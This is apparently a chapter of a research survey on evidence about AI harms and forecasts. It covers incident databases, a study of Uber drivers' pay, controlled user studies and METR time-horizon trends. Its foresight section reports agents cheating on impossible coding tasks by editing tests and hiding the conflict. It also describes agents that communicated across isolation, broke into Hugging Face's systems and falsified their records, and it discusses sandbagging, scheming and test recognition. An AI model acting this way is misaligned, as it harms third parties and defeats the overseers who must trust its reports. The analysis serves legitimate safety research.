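Incident records describe particular events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically searches news coverage for AI incidents and hazards.

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a kind of harm can happen. If a hospital chatbot has given one patient a dangerous dose, its safeguards can fail to prevent this. Trends are much harder to infer, because an incident database counts reports, and most incidents may never be reported.

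Reports of chatbot dosing errors can rise while the number of errors falls. Suppose reports rise from 100 one year to 150 the next. If staff reported 10% of errors in the first year and 20% in the second, perhaps after a newspaper investigation, the true number fell from 1,000 to 750. If they reported 10% in both years, it rose from 1,000 to 1,500. The report counts fit both cases, so interpreting them requires a denominator, in this case the number of errors that actually occurred.

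It also needs a measure of use. If the number of hospitals using the chatbot doubled from 200 to 400 while errors fell from 1,000 to 750, errors per hospital fell from 5 to fewer than 2. A regulator would want this rate to judge whether the chatbot has become safer, and the total to decide how many investigators to hire.

Researchers can estimate the reporting rate by examining every case at a few hospitals and checking how many reached the database. They can also compare two independent lists. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list includes 40% of the incidents on the first, which suggests that it includes about 40% of all incidents, so its 80 entries imply a total of about 200. This comparison would work poorly for the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor because both depend heavily on the news. Both would tend to include the incidents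 that reporters cover and miss the rest, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low.

News coverage also favours events with a date and a victim, and the shortlisting gap in Barcelona had neither. If an analyst left a woman off a shortlist, she would probably never have known, and one omission would not have made a story. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues interviewed a governance researcher who valued incident case studies as indicators of impending risk. They concluded that evidence of harm at scale was still lacking.

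### Interviews and fieldwork

Interviews and fieldwork show how a harm happens and what it means to the people affected, but they are poor at showing how common it is. If a problem affects one user in five, ten interviews with randomly chosen users have an 89% chance of including at least one affected person. But if three of the ten describe the problem, the true share could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. Most interview studies do not choose people at random, which makes any estimate of frequency even less reliable.

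Researchers can also use fieldwork to decide what to measure. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues spent two years working with Uber drivers in Britain and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Two of the researchers regularly spent days in its office and also went to trade union meetings and protests. Worker Info Exchange helped 258 drivers use their data protection rights to obtain Uber's records of their work, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers then met to discuss early charts and suggest what to measure.

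One question was what counts as an hour of work. Uber pays drivers from when they accept a job until they drop off the passenger. A British employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld, also counted the time they spend waiting with the app on. A driver who earns £20 in an hour, with 40 minutes on jobs and 20 minutes waiting, makes £30 an hour by Uber's definition and £20 by the tribunal's. A researcher who accepted Uber's definition would have missed much of what drivers were complaining about.

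Binns and colleagues calculated pay both ways, before and after 2023, when Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", which let the passenger's fare and the driver's fee vary independently. Uber had previously taken a fixed 25% of each fare. In the year after the change, its median share rose, and on some trips it took as much as 50%. Average hourly pay fell in real terms, even by Uber's definition, and drivers spent more of their time waiting.

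The trip records came from Uber's own systems, so the drivers' opinions could not have altered them. But the drivers were volunteers, recruited through an organisation that campaigns on their behalf, and they may have been worse off than other drivers. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from that of other changes in 2023, such as in the number of drivers competing for jobs. This problem affects the figures for Uber's share of fares less than those for pay, because Uber sets its own share.

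### Controlled studies of users

In a controlled study, researchers randomly assign people to use different versions of a system, or to work without it, and compare the results. For example, half of a group of recruiters might see an AI score beside each application while the other half see only the application. Because the groups are random, if the recruiters with scores invite fewer women to interview, the scores are the likely cause.

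Studies of this kind can overturn an assumption that seemed too obvious to test. *Studying People to Study AI* gives the example of explainable AI, a field that built tools to show people how a model reached its answer. Its researchers assumed that explanations would help people make better decisions. When other researchers tested the tools on users, they found that explanations could lead people to rely too much on the model and make worse decisions.

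Controlled studies can also fill gaps left by an audit. Obermeyer and colleagues could not tell from their data why Black patients received less care, but they cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. This supports the view that doctor-patient relations are part of the explanation, although the trial did not involve the algorithm.

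The main weakness is a lack of realism. Participants usually spend an hour or so on an artificial task, whereas a recruiter may use the same software for years. Results also tend to describe the average participant, who may not be the person at risk. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". Cost is another obstacle. One researcher who lost a major grant could not run a study estimated at $300,000, while another said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Companies also update some models too often for anyone to test each version on people.

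### How researchers value studies of people

Bo and colleagues also surveyed 93 researchers: 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy or ethical theory. In every discipline, respondents said they would like to use studies of people more than they currently do. The commonest obstacle was lack of time, followed by lack of money. (People asked what they would ideally do tend to be ambitious, so this gap may overstate the unmet demand.)

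Such studies are rare in published research. *Whose Safety?* found that 10.5% of ethics papers included a study of people, compared with 1.1% of safety papers.

Bo and colleagues then described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be for each, on a five-point scale. They subtracted the rating for methods that do not study people, such as automated benchmarks, from the rating for methods that do. The starting point in their statistical model is a sociotechnical researcher considering a serious risk that is already present. The other rows show how the preference for studying people changes:

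| | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting preference | 0.74 |
| If the risk is low | −0.38 |
| If the risk lies in the future | −0.33 |
| If the researcher is technical | −0.32 |
| If the researcher works in governance | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |

For a technical researcher considering a serious future risk, the preference is 0.74 − 0.33 − 0.32 = 0.09 points, or almost none. This fits the idea that researchers turn to other evidence when there are no affected people to study yet. However, there were only two future risks (human extinction and the loss of minority languages) and two present ones (biased decisions and programmers losing their skills), so the difference could come from the particular risks or the methods offered. For extinction, one method was interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI systems, which a respondent might reasonably have thought less useful than studying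 the systems themselves.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 meeting of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, and found other participants through social media and searches for authors. More than 90% of respondents worked in North America or Europe. People who attend a conference meant to bring disciplines together are probably more open to unfamiliar methods than most, so the survey may understate how much the disciplines disagree. Bo and colleagues all do research on people, which may have influenced how they framed the questions.

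### What this evidence misses

Evidence from deployed systems arrives late. Obermeyer and colleagues published in 2019 about patients treated between 2013 and 2015, and Galdón-Clavell's hiring records ended four years before her paper appeared. By then, the people affected had missed the care or the job. Late evidence still helps future applicants when society can reverse the harm, as with a biased shortlist, but after an irreversible harm there may be no later chance to use the evidence.

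The numbers may not apply to the next system either. A ratio of 0.76 for full-time jobs in Barcelona is almost no guide to the ratio in another city that uses different software. An explanation of what went wrong can apply more widely. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where police look, much as medical costs partly reflect who gets care. An auditor can therefore look for the same mistake, a badly chosen prediction target, in a system nobody has studied. But knowing about this mistake offers little help in judging whether a future system might resist shutdown.

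Slow harms are especially easy to miss. Suppose AI coding assistants gradually weaken programmers' ability to find errors without help. No single incident would reveal the loss, and a one-hour experiment would be too short to detect it. If researchers began testing ten years from now, they might struggle to find programmers who had never used an assistant for comparison. They would therefore need to start measuring skills before they knew whether there was a problem.

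Researchers who work with affected communities reply that people often notice a harm before any metric shows it. The Uber study supports this view. Drivers objected that dynamic pricing hid how Uber calculated their pay, and Uber gave them no figure for its average share of fares until December 2024. Researchers used the drivers' complaints to decide which records to request and what to calculate from them.

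Drivers could notice because they could compare their pay with what they used to earn. Patients the health-care algorithm passed over had no such comparison. Many would not have known they had a score, and none could see that White patients with the same score were healthier.

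## What counts as evidence of a harm that has not happened?

Foresight researchers use five kinds of evidence because they cannot audit a harm that has not happened or interview its victims. The table lists the five from weakest to strongest. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under set conditions. A staged experiment places a model in an artificial situation to see whether a predicted behaviour appears. A precursor is a smaller event of the same kind as the harm researchers fear.

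| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves as an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | The harm is possible in principle | Real systems can do what the argument describes |
| Capability evaluation | A system can do it when told to | The system would do it without being told |
| Staged experiment | A system does it untold in at least one artificial situation | Real use produces similar situations |
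| Observed precursor | A system has done it in the world, with limited damage | Nothing would stop a larger version |
| The harm itself | The harm can happen | It will happen again |

Each kind of evidence tests the assumption in the row above it. The claim that AI agents will pursue a goal by means their operators did not authorise has now been through most of these steps. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs, as well as answering questions.)

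### From an argument to a capability

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells an old example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which people ask a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers to help it find the proof.

Two claims from Bostrom support the example. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. A machine could therefore do great damage without malice.

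Minsky's example shows that the danger is coherent, but his machine has no goal except the proof. A model trained on human writing and then taught to follow instructions might behave quite differently. Even critics of this research accept a more practical argument. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that developers train models with rewards that only approximate what they want, and that models have often earned such rewards in unwanted ways.

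ExploitGym, a computer security benchmark, is an example of a capability evaluation. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness to exploit. A high score shows that the agent can break into software when told to, but not whether it would break into software it wasn't told to attack. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a capability, which is something a system can do, from a *propensity*, which is something it tends to do.

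A low score is ambiguous too. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, so an agent that solved every solvable task would score only 60–70%.

### Impossible coding tasks

To measure propensity, researchers need a situation in which an agent can succeed only by breaking the rules. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates one by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification fails these tests, so an agent that passes must have cheated, for example by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer.

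In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a smaller version on newer models and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They wrote 20 short programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's specification. In one task, the specification said to ignore case and punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test expected the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

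Five models attempted each task under six conditions, for a total of 600 attempts. Each condition used one of three levels of pressure (none, repeated failure, or a threat of shutdown), with or without a note that a human auditor would review every change. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated.

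Neither the pressure nor the auditor had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The agents cheated about as often when nobody had threatened them, so the result doesn't support the idea that agents cheat to avoid shutdown.

The agents' instructions conflicted. Following the specification meant failing a test, and the task would not be accepted if a test failed. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority, there was no cheating in 280 further attempts. These included attempts by two more models that had cheated 69% and 100% of the time without that sentence. Much of the cheating was therefore a way of resolving the conflict. The conflict is less of an excuse for the agents' failure to disclose it. The three models that cheated in the main experiment recognised the conflict in their written reasoning 95% of the time, but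 clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time.

Clear instructions reduce cheating much more on some tasks than on others. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate on short programming problems from 92% to 1% by using the strictest of four prompts. On larger tasks based on real software, a similar change of wording cut it only from 66% to 54%, while letting the agent stop and ask for human help cut it to 9%. A cheating rate measured in one situation therefore may not hold in another.

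The perfect record of the two Claude models also doesn't rule out cheating. If a model cheats in none of 120 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, and the uncertainty is greater here because the 120 attempts repeat only 20 tasks. A rate of 1% would matter a great deal for a model that handles millions of tasks.

Asking models what they would do is a poor substitute for observing what they do. When Ozer and Nti gave seven models 700 workplace dilemmas, the models chose a shortcut only once. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose one, but it later cheated in most of its coding attempts.

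### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

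About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible. METR found that they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so they could cheat. Their instructions limited the methods they could use, and they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside those limits. They also wrongly expected a check that OpenAI had never set up, and could have passed the test without attacking anyone.

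This incident is an observed case of agents using unauthorised means, and a precursor for the larger claim that people could permanently lose control of AI. It is better evidence than a staged experiment because nobody designed it to produce the behaviour and the company was real. The broken tasks in ExploitGym accidentally recreated Zhong and colleagues' experiment, and this time a clear rule about permitted means did not prevent the cheating.

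Several predictions came before the attack. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned against giving machines purposes that differ from human intentions. In 2016, AI researchers described reward hacking, in which a system improves its score without doing what its designers intended, as a practical safety problem. In October 2025, nine months before the attack, Zhong and colleagues warned that cheating on tests could make AI agents unreliable in real use. The incident bears out all three as descriptions of how such systems can behave. None included a date or probability, so they can't be scored as forecasts. They also lacked details that would have shown specialists what to expect, and one of METR's investigators titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

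The agents' behavior also matches the theory only in part. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will protect their ability to pursue their goals, and these agents did acquire access and credentials. But some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Many of these agents had little left to lose, so their choice could still fit the theory, though the theory did not predict it.

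The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 active on the shared message board when it began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. These agents had already found one another and were mostly trying to cheat. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, including some that never had the opportunity to take part. If the total was 20,000, then 3.5% took part.

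### What the incident leaves untested

The agents used unauthorised means to reach a goal that people had given them. As far as METR reports, they did not adopt a goal of their own that would outlast the test. It is less clear whether they deliberately deceived people. In at least 20% of the transcripts, agents showed interest in falsifying their own records, and in about 7% they successfully tried it on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. But at least one agent also gave Hugging Face a misleadingly innocent description of a malicious change.

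The incident also does not show whether people could stop a larger attack. The defenders were partly lucky, because most of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. A precursor also helps only if people draw the right lesson from it. This incident followed an earlier warning in late June, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI paused some tests, addressed the weakness and restarted on 7 July.

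OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out three questions that matter most for larger claims: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. METR wants such investigations to cover root causes and accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

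OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says that nothing else important was removed without disclosure. One reader of the version posted on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the same powers as air crash investigators.

There was too much material for people to read in six days, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The counts of agents and messages are probably reliable enough for most purposes, but METR's account of the agents' motives deserves more caution.

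### Anecdotes, controls and loaded words

A year before the attack, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published criticisms of research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had collected impressive examples, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

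Some famous evidence of scheming is similarly weak. According to one story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Missing controls are a separate problem. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Ordinary instruction-following could also explain this result, so researchers need a control condition to distinguish it from sandbagging.

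An alarming story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. If researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, it may sometimes carry on. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving it equally contradictory instructions about choosing between two desserts. If the model wavered, the result would be formally the same, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. They also object to words such as "pretending", which one paper uses 137 times, because a model can play many roles, and playing one well does not show that it would behave that way otherwise.

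Researchers who worry about worst cases reply that a single example can be enough. This is correct for a capability, since one real break-in proves that a break-in is possible, but one example doesn't establish a propensity. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out, because a single bad call doesn't show whether the player was cheating or made a mistake. Another reply is that models change every few months, so a study with every possible control might arrive too late to be useful. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but think the field has favoured speed too heavily.

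Later experiments have adopted some of their advice. Ozer and Nti registered their hypotheses, counted every attempt and tested a rival explanation. Their result partly supported the critics, because removing the conflict in the instructions removed the cheating. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes experiments that compare matched pairs of situations for agents in 16 kinds of work. The situations in each pair have the same pressure, tools and opportunities, and differ only in whether the agent still has the original limits on its task.

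The Hugging Face incident avoids one criticism because it involved no invented story about blackmail or shutdown. It also weakens Summerfield and colleagues' argument that a model that can scheme but has no propensity to do so is less worrying because, if it is fully compliant, "you can tell them what to do". OpenAI had told its agents which means to use, and hundreds of them used others. Summerfield and colleagues' warning about language still applies to METR's account, which says that agents "volunteered" and expressed "great excitement". OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. These extracts are best treated as illustrations, and the counts are better evidence of how widespread the behaviour was.

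### Systems that fail and tests that mislead

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that "Deployed AI systems often do not work". They object that researchers and policymakers argue about whether a system has the right values before asking whether it functions. An argument about a machine that outwits humanity depends on the machine being very competent, and that assumption needs evidence if real systems can't reliably sort job applications.

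Capability evaluations are meant to provide evidence of harms that have not happened, but that evidence is incomplete. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) draws on work by Raji and colleagues to warn that some faults appear only in realistic use, so a good test score does not rule them out.

But a system can be incompetent at its task and still be dangerous. The Hugging Face agents misread the scoring system, often duplicated one another's work and had found no general way to cheat by 13 July, yet they broke into a company. The people and systems around them had failed too, since many of the tasks were broken and the barriers between the agents did not hold. Foresight research, like research on present harms, should therefore ask Raji and colleagues' question about which parts of the system work and what happens when the others don't.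 Their objection is strongest against scenarios in which an AI must carry out a long plan without serious mistakes.

A benchmark can also work as designed and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

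Some mathematics exams, for example, ban calculators, so examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model that does well on these exams may still fail when the numbers are larger.

Bean and colleagues covered conference papers up to 2024, so their percentages may not describe the tests that AI companies now use for dangerous capabilities. A paper that offers no evidence of its test's validity may still contain a good test. Poor validity also does not favour either side of the argument, because a bad test can as easily miss a dangerous ability as indicate one that does not exist.

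*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes two checks. Results from different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with results from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Tests of cheating do badly on the first check. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of Zhong and colleagues' large software tasks but only 2.9% of their short problems, although the researchers had altered the tests in both sets in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every shortcut in conversation but took most of those it met while coding. There may be no single "propensity to cheat" for these tests to measure. If so, researchers will have to test agents in the settings where people plan to use them.

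### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which is the usual fear. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it might also behave worse, if it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A staged experiment can therefore underestimate or overestimate how badly the model would behave in real use.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group found that artificially strengthening or weakening this recognition changed behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. Another found that adding statements about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. A third tried something similar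 on open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. These studies used different models and measured different behaviours, so they may all be right.

A model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning, so the lack of any mention does not show that it behaved as it would with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have. The same paper reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

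Summerfield and colleagues doubt that "awareness" is the right word for models' ability to detect tests. In one well-known study, models read transcripts and identified which came from tests at a rate better than chance. Sorting other conversations correctly does not show that a model recognises when it is being tested itself, or that it would act on that recognition.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had identified their task as a test, and some had read the paper describing it. They still behaved badly, and a real company suffered the break-in. Evaluators usually worry that a test will fail to predict what happens outside it, but a test can also cause a real incident if the agent has enough access.

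### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

The steps from argument to observed harm fit some catastrophes better than others. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, her version of accumulative risk, smaller harms first weaken society, and a further shock then sets off the collapse.

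Her example of the second is set in 2040. Forged media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals can hack household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Because each problem makes the others harder to fix, the final shock need not be large. People who distrust official information, for instance, respond more slowly to a cyberattack, and a mishandled attack gives them more reason for distrust.

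AI ethics researchers already study many of these harms. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, said in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the two could be describing different stages of the same risk.

A sudden catastrophe may have few or no earlier cases to count, so researchers have to rely on arguments, evaluations, staged experiments and whatever precursors occur. A catastrophe that builds gradually should produce measurable trends, such as longer recovery times after disruptions, falling trust in institutions, or failures that spread further from one sector to another. The methods used to study present harms are well suited to finding these trends.

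Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against the decisive hypothesis. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or zero. Even at 1%, the chance of getting through ten years safely is about 90%, so ten years without a catastrophe should lower that person's confidence in the 1% figure only from 50% to about 47.5%.

Better evidence would come from testing the steps that the hypothesis depends on. The hypothesis would lose support if increasingly capable agents stopped using unauthorised means even on long, realistic tasks with strong incentives to cheat, or if their abilities levelled off well short of what a takeover would require. Existing results on cheating are mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the study's large software tasks, but that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. If warning signs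 grew slowly and people had plenty of time to respond to each, that would count against the claim that the catastrophe must be abrupt.

The accumulative hypothesis would lose support if AI use and AI-related harms kept growing while societies recovered from disruptions as quickly as before. It would also lose support if the harms did not interact, so that a wave of forged videos, for example, had no effect on how well a country handled a cyberattack. But Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and leaves open where the critical threshold lies. Without a threshold, a defender could dismiss any improvement as a pause before the next decline. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to say in advance which measures they expect to worsen, by how much and by when.

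Even a clear decline in trust in institutions would not be enough to support the hypothesis, because trust can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. A study would also have to show that AI contributed to the decline and that one harm made another worse. A flat trend would not refute the hypothesis either, because Kasirzadeh's model includes tipping points, at which a seemingly stable system changes suddenly.

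The Hugging Face incident could be an early version of a sudden loss of control, or one of many disruptions that make shared digital infrastructure less dependable. Researchers could help to test both interpretations by recording how many such incidents occur per million agent runs, how many organisations each one affects, and how long those organisations take to recover.

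## How far ahead can AI forecasts see, and how accurate have they been?

Foresight researchers also forecast when AI systems will reach particular abilities, and some of those dates have now passed. Most of the forecasts that can be checked looked about three years ahead or less, and they erred in both directions. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI's progress, while *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Few forecasts that look decades ahead can be checked, apart from early predictions of human-level machines, which failed.

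### Trends, experts and base rates

Forecasters usually extend a trend, ask experts or reason from a base rate. Extending a trend works as long as whatever drove the past growth continues. Asking experts is harder to justify. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable and that political experts did worse than crude extrapolation in one long study. But it also notes that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and that the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's.

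A base rate depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored old forecasts about which countries would become declared nuclear powers. The forecasters had considered 21 plausible candidates in 1988 and 21 in 1997, many of them on both lists. In 5 of these 42 cases, the candidate declared itself a nuclear power within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. If both lists had included all of the world's 200 or so states, the same five cases would have given a rate of about 1%. For machines that match people at most work, there is no agreed list of candidates from which to calculate a base rate.

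All three methods get worse as the horizon lengthens, partly because small errors in a growth rate compound. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, based on the computing power it might need. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who says Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. If 200% means that efficiency triples each year, her estimate of efficiency would be too low by a factor of 2.3 after one year, 65 after five years and more than 4,000 after ten.

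Feedback on long-range forecasts also comes late. Someone who forecasts 25 years ahead may retire before seeing the first result, while monthly sales forecasters can learn from dozens of results in a few years.

The thing being forecast can change too, even within a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk of AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast.

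### From five hours to a working month

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known trend in AI forecasting. It is the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. To measure those times, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success, allowed them up to eight hours, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Leaving out the people who failed probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

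METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is 31 times as long, and since five doublings multiply a number by 32, the model's successors would need almost exactly five. The date depends on which part of the trend the forecaster extends:

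| Trend measured since | Doubling time | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The starting year alone changes the forecast date by almost 18 months. The starting value is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which gives dates from April 2027 to January 2028 if the doubling time is 131 days.

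Changing the required success rate matters even more. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports METR's earlier measurements of the same model, in which its horizon for 80% success was 27 minutes. Reaching a working month from there would take eight and a half doublings, or until about December 2028 at 131 days per doubling. An employer who needs work done correctly four times out of five would therefore wait until more than a year past the headline date.

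METR's choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

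In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, with a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lowering the starting value by that much would make the dates in the table four to nine weeks later. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Opus 4.5's successors would pass 16 hours after fewer than two of the five doublings, so METR could not confirm a one-month horizon without new tests. It had already called for much longer tasks in its *February 2026 progress report*.

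So far, progress has been faster than the table implies. METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, whereas even a doubling time of 89 days would have produced only nine or ten. But one estimate with a wide margin of error can't establish a new trend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, because developers can increase that share quickly while it is small, but not indefinitely.

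### What forecasters expected in 2022

The largest check on expert forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of those questions had known answers, and the institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

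Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers four AI questions. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The Olympiad result surprised them most. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

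The four mistakes were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four results. A forecaster who did not foresee those improvements would probably have gotten every question wrong.

The forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured about 10,000.

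Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Combining the participants' forecasts made them much more accurate, but they still did not beat the trend rule.

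In November 2025, the institute launched a standing panel of 339 experts. Its members forecast AI's progress and effects roughly once a month, so researchers will eventually be able to check hundreds of answers. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results implied the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, which is an early sign that the old mistake has continued.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

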